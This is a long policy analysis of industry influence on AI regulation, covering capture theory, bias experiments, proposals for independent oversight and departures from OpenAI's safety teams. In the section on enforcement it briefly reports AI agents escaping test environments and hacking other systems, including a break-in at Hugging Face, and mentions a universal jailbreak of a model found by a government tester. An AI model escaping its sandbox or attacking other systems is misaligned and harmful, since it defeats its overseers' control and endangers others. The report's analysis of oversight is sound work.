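The same influences can also work against an industry. Many people join the US Environmental Protection Agency because they want to protect the environment, and scholars often cite it as an agency that industry has not captured. AI safety teams also attract people with strong beliefs. Those beliefs are more likely to protect the public if staff see themselves as its defenders rather than as members of a company that must win.

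### Who is hired and who stays

An organisation's outlook can change through staff turnover, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a safety team has 100 members, half of whom think the company is taking too much risk. Each year 20 per cent of the worried members leave, but only 10 per cent of the others do. The company fills every vacancy fairly, so half the new staff are also worried. After five years only about 41 of the 100 members are worried, and the number eventually settles at about 33, even though no manager has put pressure on anybody. If worried people were more likely to apply, however, the team could keep its balance or become more cautious.

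Companies can select outsiders in a similar way. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies support academics "who genuinely have ideological commitments" that match their own, which is easier than paying people to change their views. The academics remain honest, but those who agree with the companies get more money and a larger audience.

Job moves also connect these organisations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on implementing its frontier AI law. It lists 18 writers and advisers and notes that six of them changed employers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from Carnegie to Anthropic, and Dean Ball went from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, to OpenAI. Two others joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Michael Chen and Marta Ziosi both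 left Oxford, Chen for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI incidents under the law, and Ziosi for the Ada Lovelace Institute.

These moves are evidence of a shared network but not of bias, because expertise is scarce and all these employers want the same people. The report also recommends that government bodies verify what companies say about risk, which writers trying to please a future employer would be unlikely to propose. Still, such a network creates the relationships that Kwak describes.

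Some experts in Wei and colleagues' study did not think such moves were a major issue in AI policy. Others expected them to become one once governments began enforcing rules, because most credible experts either had ties to industry or would want a job in it later. None of the experts suggested that regulators already identified with the AI industry the way financial regulators had identified with banks.

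### Dependence on companies for knowledge and money

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers know they lack expertise and seek it from others, but the dominant technology companies that supply it "are not disinterested". Laws that policymakers pass in a hurry, with the companies' help, may therefore protect the companies.

University researchers have a similar problem, because they often lack the computing power to study large models without a company's help. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about standing in a circle of people at an academic conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had. This illustrates how few people in the field have no connection to the companies, though it doesn't mean the critics were insincere.

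Even government testers may agree to keep information private. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes reporting that the UK AI Security Institute, citing security and intellectual property, often does not publish its results or disclose whether companies acted on them. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, but when results are kept private, the public has to trust both the company and the institute.

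Businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed these comments to test part of the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. It used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited, then compared commenters while holding comment length constant. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Companies were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work.

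This is good evidence against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with research, at least through public comments. It is weak evidence about private meetings, where a company doesn't need to cite research. Citation counts also don't measure influence, since an official may give more weight to one page from the company that built a model than to fifty references from a university.

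### Who decides which risks count

The most detailed study of industry influence on AI policy is Wei and colleagues' set of 17 interviews, which they conducted in January and February 2024. They spoke to people from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, mostly in the United States, and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The experts most often chose these six:

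| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, measures and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research or supplying computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
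| Media capture | Paying for sponsored content or co-hosting media events | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda without saying anything false. The ethics researcher complained that companies kept attention on the text and images their models produce and away from police and military use of AI. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they know far more than anybody else. Groups concerned with jobs or civil rights may then have little to contribute. Some experts thought companies' voluntary safety frameworks also set the agenda for regulation.

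The counts show what experts believed and don't measure how much each channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and giving people a list may affect what they choose. The interviews took place before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws on frontier AI. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy, although many worried about its influence. When they described what capture would look like, most feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

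Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a harsher view in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They studied news coverage around major international AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a reasonable place to look for attempts at influence, but they seldom show whether those attempts worked.

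Yew and Judge argue that safety work itself can be a form of influence. They borrow a distinction between using technology to avoid a law and trying to change the law from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing networks and copyright. Their possible examples of avoidance include encryption, training on data spread across many devices, and artificial data, all of which can place a company's activities outside existing privacy rules. Their examples of change include tests of AI models, techniques for aligning them, and the release of open models.

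On testing, they describe a circular argument. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks, but also call the science of testing "nascent" and therefore too young for binding rules. In 2024, for example, Dario Amodei wrote about a California bill that the young state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The companies then fund research to improve the science, which makes the voluntary frameworks look more credible.

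Both halves of that argument could be true, since a test may be good enough to guide a company's own decision but too crude to write into a statute that will last for years. Yew and Judge accept that safety techniques may well work, and their paper analyses ideas and documents rather than measuring effects. Their argument gives legislators a reason to ask what would count as mature enough science. If companies never name a standard of evidence that would justify a binding rule, they can keep citing the immaturity of the science to avoid one.

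Some choices about risk are not technical. According to Austin, Sam Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman's opinion is reasonable, but engineers have no special authority on how much danger other people should accept, however well they understand the models.

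### What companies said and what their associations wanted

If companies support regulation in public while their lobbyists fight it, that suggests their shared norms serve the members. Wei and colleagues report that many who support AI rules in public are much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules on general-purpose AI. European interviewees said the largest companies may have more control over these associations than smaller members do. One expert thought an apparent industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it.

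One test of this argument is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a US government institute test their models. Large parts of the technology industry were meanwhile fighting the bill "with all their might", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open models throughout the bill. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic criticised early versions, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

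Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without many of the most disputed provisions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, while two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

The industry did not simply say one thing in public and another through its associations. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 publicly, and Anthropic broke with much of the industry over both bills. Trade associations also speak for many companies that don't train frontier models, so their opposition does not prove that Anthropic's support was insincere. The pattern does fit the weaker claim that an association speaking for all its members will tend to take a position the most reluctant of them can accept, and that legislators may mistake this for the view of the whole industry.

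### The burden on smaller rivals

Developers of open models have often complained that safety standards suit their larger, closed competitors. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do this, but the developer of an open model cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

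Cost is a more general complaint. Suppose complying with a standard costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20 per cent for one earning $50 million. The large company might support the standard even if the standard did nothing for safety, provided the business it won from struggling rivals was worth more than $10 million. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

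There are three good replies to this complaint. An economist told Wei and colleagues that training a frontier model already costs so much that compliance costs may make little difference to who can enter the market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 proposal, describes technology companies as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, although it accepts that they exploit existing rules. Legislators can also exempt small companies. SB 53, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

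Open-model developers also have their own interests. Yew and Judge note that Meta called its Llama models "open-source", a label that others disputed and that can bring lighter regulation. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law included an exemption. A model's danger does not depend on its developer's business plan. If a downloadable model could help someone make a biological weapon, the difficulty of recalling it would be a reason for more care before release, even if that placed a heavier burden on open developers.

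### Experiments on honest people

Capture theory explains why companies would want a favourable judgement. Psychologists have studied how an honest person comes to give one.

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed a series of such experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Participants all read the same file from a real Texas case, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side. They then asked everyone to predict the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and to name a fair settlement. On average, plaintiffs predicted an award about $14,500 higher than defendants did, and named a fair settlement about $17,700 higher.

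In another version, some pairs learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Of these, 6 per cent failed to settle, compared with 28 per cent of pairs who knew from the start. This suggests that much of the bias arises while people read the evidence. An AI company's safety staff know which side they are on before they see any test result.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced failures to settle from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. A company could ask the staff who draft its risk reports to do the same.

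In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied a situation closer to safety work. Participants estimated the value of a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. Auditors for the seller reported higher values than auditors for the buyer. The researchers then asked for private estimates and offered a reward for coming close to the opinion of impartial experts. A corrupt auditor would have switched to an honest figure at that point, but the gap remained. In a 2002 article about this line of research, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported that the two groups' private estimates differed by 30 per cent on average.

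One would expect this from the loyal analyst in the delayed-release example, who honestly underestimates how much an extra month of testing would reduce the risk. Paying the analyst for accuracy may not remove the bias, because the analyst already believes the estimate is accurate.

Loyalty also affects whether people report what they see. *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), by Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young, describes five studies. People who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. People who recalled reporting something tended to explain the decision in terms of fairness, while those who recalled keeping quiet tended to mention loyalty. Online workers asked to write about the importance of fairness were more likely to report another worker's misconduct than those asked to write about loyalty. In a 2019 follow-up,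 the same researchers found a related pattern in survey answers from more than 40,000 US federal employees. Surveys like this cannot establish that moral values caused the decision, but they do extend the finding beyond the laboratory.

For *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell asked employees how strongly they identified with their organisation and whether they would act unethically to benefit it, for example by misrepresenting the truth to make it look good. Identification went with greater willingness to mislead only among people who also believed strongly in returning favours. In three later studies in China and the United States, Mo Chen, Chao Chen and Oliver Sheldon (2016) found a more direct link between identification and such misconduct, and the link was stronger when people thought competition in their industry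 was fierce. All this work relies heavily on what people say they have done or would do, and they may well behave differently with a real customer.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

Unlike students who spend an hour pretending to be auditors, safety staff have training, a professional code and a reputation to lose, and their colleagues can check their work. But experience does not seem to remove the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a survey of teachers' pay negotiators in Pennsylvania, in which union leaders and school boards each listed the districts they considered comparable to their own. Average pay was $711 higher in the unions' lists than in the boards'. The 2002 article also reports an experiment with 139 professional auditors, who were more likely to approve a company's accounts when they imagined that the company had hired them.

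These studies support the claim that taking a side biases judgement, including that of professionals, but they do not show how large the bias is in an AI company. A safety team may examine a model for weeks and have to defend its conclusions to sceptical colleagues, which should correct some errors. But if those colleagues all work for the same company, they may share the bias.

Loyalty can also raise ethical standards. In nine studies reported in *Blind Loyalty?* (2016), John Angus Hildreth, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman found that people who felt loyal to a group usually cheated less than others, apparently because a pledge of loyalty made them think about ethics. Under strong competition, however, loyal people cheated more. The finding is therefore less encouraging for AI companies, whose leaders often describe their work as a race, than for organisations with no close rivals.

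A loyal employee may also argue harder than an indifferent one, because a disaster would ruin something the employee has helped to build. This protects the public only if the employee believes that the danger is real and that objecting is a way of being loyal. Executives strongly influence the second belief. If they promote people who raise problems, staff will learn that loyalty includes disagreement.

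Companies can gain from a rule without the public losing. Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for assuming that the two interests conflict. In the five-company example, a common rule on delaying releases left every company better off and brought the public a net gain of $950 million per company, or $4.75 billion in all. The companies wrote the rule and profited from it, but that does not make it capture, because the public gained too.

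Now suppose that the same rule drives a small developer of open models out of business. The five companies gain its customers, and the public loses its products and the lower prices that came with competition. The rule would still be good for the public unless that loss exceeded $4.75 billion. Deciding whether a shared norm serves the public therefore requires estimating both the danger it prevents and the competition it destroys. The five companies' staff would have most of the information needed to estimate the danger, but they would also have a reason to prefer a high estimate.

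## The case for outside checks, and how far they should go

People who favour outside checks accept part of each of the other two views. They think a company's staff know its models best but also have reasons to judge them favourably, so somebody else should examine the staff's evidence. They disagree about how much power the outsiders should have. Some would let government officials check companies' claims, some would have independent bodies write standards and audit companies against them, and others want a public regulator that can stop a release.

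The delayed-release example shows why it matters how much power outside checkers have. With the original figures, the public gains if the month's delay lowers the chance of the accident by more than 0.2 percentage points, but the company gains only if the reduction is more than 4 points. Suppose the true reduction is 1 point and a loyal analyst puts it at 0.1. An outsider who re-examines the tests can correct the estimate, but the company would still lose $150 million by waiting. Better evidence will change its decision only if something else makes the release expensive, such as a penalty or angry customers, or if an official can forbid it.

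### "Trust but verify"

The mildest form of outside checking lets companies design their own safety practices. They disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies check whether their claims are true. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended this "trust but verify" approach in 2025, and California's SB 53 follows it.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. Requiring disclosure is useful in the meantime, because if companies report their methods and accidents for a few years, legislators will know much more about which stricter rules are worth having. The paper accepts that California's SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject. It recommends that the state strengthen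 the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Officials also need less expertise to do this work than to write technical rules, because they can start from a company's own argument and look for errors in it. They do need to know which models exist. Hadfield (2026) proposes a register of frontier models as one of three legal mechanisms in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*.

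The main weakness is that a company can easily keep its promises if it promises little. If its safety framework allows a release after one weak test, an official can confirm that staff ran the test and reported the score honestly, but the public will be no safer. Gathering evidence also works better for dangers that first show up in small accidents than for one whose first clear sign would be a catastrophe. And it may not yet be possible to check some of the most important claims. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

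### Independent standards and private overseers

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI lacks a written standard that frontier companies must meet and auditors who check them against it. Gadinis thinks well of many of the companies' own procedures. Microsoft's internal reviewers, for example, have handled more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But nobody independent checks that such procedures were carried out.

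Gadinis does not want a federal agency to do the checking. Gadinis says that since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. A president could dismiss the head of an AI regulator at will.

The alternative he recommends comes from accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up an international committee to write accounting standards, and for 25 years it was, in Gadinis's word, a "club". Then the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies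 to use the board's standards.

This history supports Gadinis's design, but it also shows how much the design depended on a public agency. The club reformed because the Commission withheld recognition that the club wanted. AI companies can already sell their models without such recognition, so a standards board for AI would need another way to put pressure on them. Accountants had also been measuring profits for centuries, while the science of testing frontier models is only a few years old.

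Other proposals would have the state license private regulators. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggested that governments require companies to buy oversight from one. They argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements, and that self-regulation does not make companies answer to those demands. (Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI at the time, and Clark worked for Anthropic.) Competition could push private regulators to develop better and cheaper tests. It could also reward the most lenient regulators, unless the government checked their results and revoked the licences of those that fell short.

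As first introduced, California's SB 813 offered companies a shield against tort claims (lawsuits over harm) if they met the standards of a licensed private overseer, according to The Dispatch. Such a shield lowers the share of the harm that a company bears. If it cut that share from 5 to 2 per cent in the delayed-release example, the lower risk would be worth $20 million to the company instead of $50 million, and the overseer's standards would have to make up for the weaker incentive. California will soon start to designate and supervise private verifiers, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

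*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for combining private expertise with public power, a supervised self-regulatory organisation. Every developer of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to follow the organisation's rules. Technical staff would draft the rules, and a board would vote on them, with independent members outnumbering industry members by two or three. A government supervisor would then have to approve each rule. It could also request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate.

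Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for use inside the company. A developer that disputed a finding could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The supervisor's approval is legally required as well as a safeguard, because US courts limit the power Congress can give to private bodies. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that opponents of a similar authority for horse racing have challenged it in court.

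### A regulator that can stop a release

Supporters of a public regulator think private bodies can help but should not be in charge. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026) asks who gets to decide when and how companies deploy AI models. Steele is a former Treasury official now at the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, and writes that self-regulatory organisations could be a piece of the puzzle "but never the entire thing". In *Fear Itself*, the institute's president, Wilkins (2026), wants workers and civil society to take part in democratic oversight.

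Ramzanali and Lenhart draw the same lesson from FINRA, the brokers' organisation. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency oversees and approves its work. Without such a law or agency, an AI body would enforce only the industry's own standards. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect people's data.

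A regulator's power to keep a product off the market may matter more than its power to impose fines. Drug companies cannot sell a medicine in the US until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the AI Now Institute considers this control critical to the agency's effectiveness. Fines, by contrast, are "little more than a budget line" for the largest technology companies.

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would give the government a power of this kind over the most advanced models. Stan (2026) relays the terms from Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI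 laws, so it could replace California's checks with weaker ones if the final federal powers were modest. The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes a government licence for every frontier model. Approved independent auditors would check each model against standards from a neutral technical agency. A company's audit would count as approved a set time after submission, as in US merger reviews. That would prevent endless delay, but an understaffed agency might let dangerous models through by missing the deadline.

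### Power, evidence and accountability

| | Trust but verify | Independent standards and auditors | Public regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The company, within legal duties to disclose | A board separate from the companies | Legislators and the agency |
| Who sees the evidence? | Officials, and the public in part | Auditors | The agency and any auditors it approves |
| Who can stop a release? | The company | The company, unless a law or its customers insist on an auditor's approval | The agency, subject to appeal in court |
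| Who answers to voters? | The officials who check claims, but not the executives who decide on the release | Nobody directly, though public regulators may veto board appointments | The head of the agency, through elected politicians |

Only a public regulator would give the power to stop a release to people whom voters can remove, even if only indirectly. This matters because how much danger to accept is partly a question of values. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* describes most of the choices in AI regulation as "deeply value-laden" and assigns them to government. But whether a test can detect a particular ability is a technical question that elections don't help answer. A sensible division would therefore have elected officials set the acceptable level of risk and independent experts measure the actual risk, though the two jobs are hard to separate when the measurements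 are poor.

### How to build an independent overseer

The choice between a public and a private body may matter less than where the body gets its money, staff and access to models. That is the view of Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the issuers of the bonds they rated, a practice that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA reserves a majority of its board seats for public members, but Nguyen and colleagues do not think that the make-up of a board offers enough protection. They would split the work into three parts with separate finances:

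- Neutral organisations would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without any money from AI companies.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use.
- Institutions with a record of public service would evaluate the models. A defence research organisation such as RAND could work with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

Companies now grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, so a reviewer who criticises one model may not see the next. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The agreement would also cover models that a company uses only internally. They also propose stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators, so that the job is not merely a step towards working for an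 AI company.

A certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date because companies keep changing their models. Nguyen and colleagues would instead certify a company's testing process and its continuous monitoring, and state openly that early results are provisional. They also want rules about secrecy in place before the first classified finding. A body that can examine every company's unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies, but too much secrecy would leave the public unable to judge its work. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups.

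This advice conflicts with Thomas's plan about funding. Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers, so that no single AI developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. But Google is both a large provider of computing power and a frontier developer, so it would keep some of that leverage. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by barring industry money from standard-setting, but they do not say who would pay instead. A legislature could pay, but it could also cut the budget if enough of its members objected to the standards.

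### Public agencies can fail too

The regulators Stigler described served the industries they oversaw, and those Kwak described came to share the outlook of banks. So moving a decision from a company to a government agency does not guarantee that it will serve the public. An agency can also come to serve whoever controls it politically. The June export controls on Anthropic's models and the White House's reported pressure on OpenAI to limit a release both ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

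Supporters of a regulator can reply that the June episode is a reason to pass a proper law that states the grounds for blocking a model and lets the company appeal. Political control also benefits voters, who can elect a different president if they dislike a regulator's decisions. A regulator cannot be both fully answerable to elected politicians and fully protected from them. Thomas tries to get some of both by giving most decisions to a board whose members the president cannot remove, and keeping a politically controlled supervisor above it.

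Capture is also harder when an industry has to win over several bodies with different funders. But this protection is weaker against the kind of capture Kwak describes, because the staff of all those bodies may come from the same small network.

A more practical objection is that government lacks the expertise. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging the companies' safeguards, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). City Journal goes further and says that nobody in government can or should try to work these things out, and that those creating the disruption must frame any sensible regulation. Pay is a large part of the problem. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Congress could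 in theory let an agency pay that much, but Thomas points out that it doesn't write such laws for civil servants.

Britain's AI Security Institute is good evidence against the stronger form of this objection. Gadinis reports that it received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of request) and published the result. So a government body can do useful tests if it has talented staff and access to the model. It is less certain that the United States would build a comparable body. Its own testing centre has had three names, according to Kornbluh. The centre remains inside the Commerce Department, which Thomas describes as leaning towards industry.

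A regulator may also be too cautious, because people notice an accident after an approval more than the benefits they miss during a delay. Suppose the regulator in the delayed-release example counts all the harm from an accident but only a tenth of the cost of waiting. It would order the delay if that cut the risk by more than 0.02 percentage points, although the public gains only if the cut is more than 0.2 points. Its worst mistake would cost the public about $180 million. The company, left alone, would refuse any delay that cut the risk by less than 4 points, and its worst mistake would cost about $3.8 billion. With these figures, an overcautious regulator is a much smaller problem than an unchecked company. That could change if the regulator blocked a model for years, or if the model's medical or scientific benefits were very large.

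Incumbents may gain from public rules too. Membership of Thomas's organisation would determine who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so established companies would want to decide who belongs. Thomas would leave that decision to the government supervisor. Steele also acknowledges the danger, and describes the main challenge as regulating AI without locking in a few incumbents at the public's expense. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose an agency with a duty to promote competition, which would at least give it a reason to check whether the rules favour incumbents.

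### What public authorities already do

Public authorities are already using their existing powers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. Ramzanali and Lenhart call this reliance on laws written for other purposes "regulatory debt".

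The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The company in the example saved $150 million by releasing early, so it would expect to lose money overall if it thought the chance of paying that fine was more than one in four. Some lawyers argue, however, that the law's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased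 models.

All these actions followed incidents. They can punish a company and make others more careful, but they do not let officials examine a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement about oversight is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster progress, and evidence cannot settle that part. Much of the rest depends on four factual questions. The more discouraging the answers, the stronger the case for a regulator that can block a release.

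- **How do safety staff act under pressure?** If they object when caution is expensive, and executives listen, governments can safely leave more to the companies.
- **Do industries police themselves?** A standards body without government oversight deserves more trust if similar bodies have punished their own members.
- **Do outside reviewers stay independent?** Auditing cannot work as Gadinis hopes if auditors come to depend on the companies they audit.
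- **Does disclosure work?** "Trust but verify" requires companies to reveal serious problems and somebody with enough power to act on them.

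## What AI safety staff have done when safety was costly to their company

Outsiders usually learn of arguments between safety staff and their managers only through what follows, such as a resignation, an open letter or a postponed training run. Nearly all the public examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some reflect well on the companies.

### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Chips that run safety experiments cannot train or run products at the same time. Less than a year later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI never provided the promised resources, according to *AI companies are competing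 for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024).

When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes this remark and Leike's statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for quite some time. Sam Altman publicly replied that Leike was right about how much the company still had to do, and that it was committed to doing it. Sutskever left without publicly criticising OpenAI's approach to safety.

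The reported shortfall in computing power is one of the stronger pieces of evidence against a company, because OpenAI had promised a definite amount. Researchers who complain about priorities may want more for their own field, but whether a company met a published figure does not depend on anyone's opinion of what the field deserves. However, the evidence for the shortfall comes from journalists rather than from an OpenAI account of how much computing power the team used.

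Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) and that only about 16 remained by August. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "sort of individually giving up". Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his count leaves out anyone OpenAI hired to do similar work elsewhere in the organisation.

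Some of those who left went to a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do almost the same job, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, followed in August, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Both moved to another company that builds frontier AI, so their departures are evidence about OpenAI, not the whole industry.

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and dissolved it early in 2026, moving its seven members to other teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. The company called the change a routine reorganisation (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Joshua Achiam, who led the team, said that its research was "wrapping up" (quoted in Tech Brew's *One exit after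 another*). He became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

That is weak evidence of a retreat from safety, because the team was small and promoting a mission is different from testing models. But OpenAI had also described the team's work more broadly, as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". If that description was accurate, it is reasonable to ask who does that work now.

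OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to place its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety affected far more people. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, according to WIRED. Chen also said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

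Chen's argument is a good one. Safety staff who first see a model when it is nearly finished can do little except approve it or object, whereas staff who work with the researchers can change how the company trains it. But they then depend on those researchers for information, goodwill and perhaps promotion, and Kwak thinks overseers come to share an industry's outlook through such relationships. To find out which effect is larger, one would have to compare launches before and after the change.

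Both sides of the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team agree that different senior employees now handle biological and cyber risks. Constantin objected that no single team had a complete view of the risks any more, and OpenAI replied that all these people report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

Several senior people left OpenAI around this time, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports these exits alongside those of the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. One of its sources described the wider departures as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. When so many executives leave at once, a safety leader's exit alone is not evidence of a disagreement about safety.

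### Resignations over the race and over advertising

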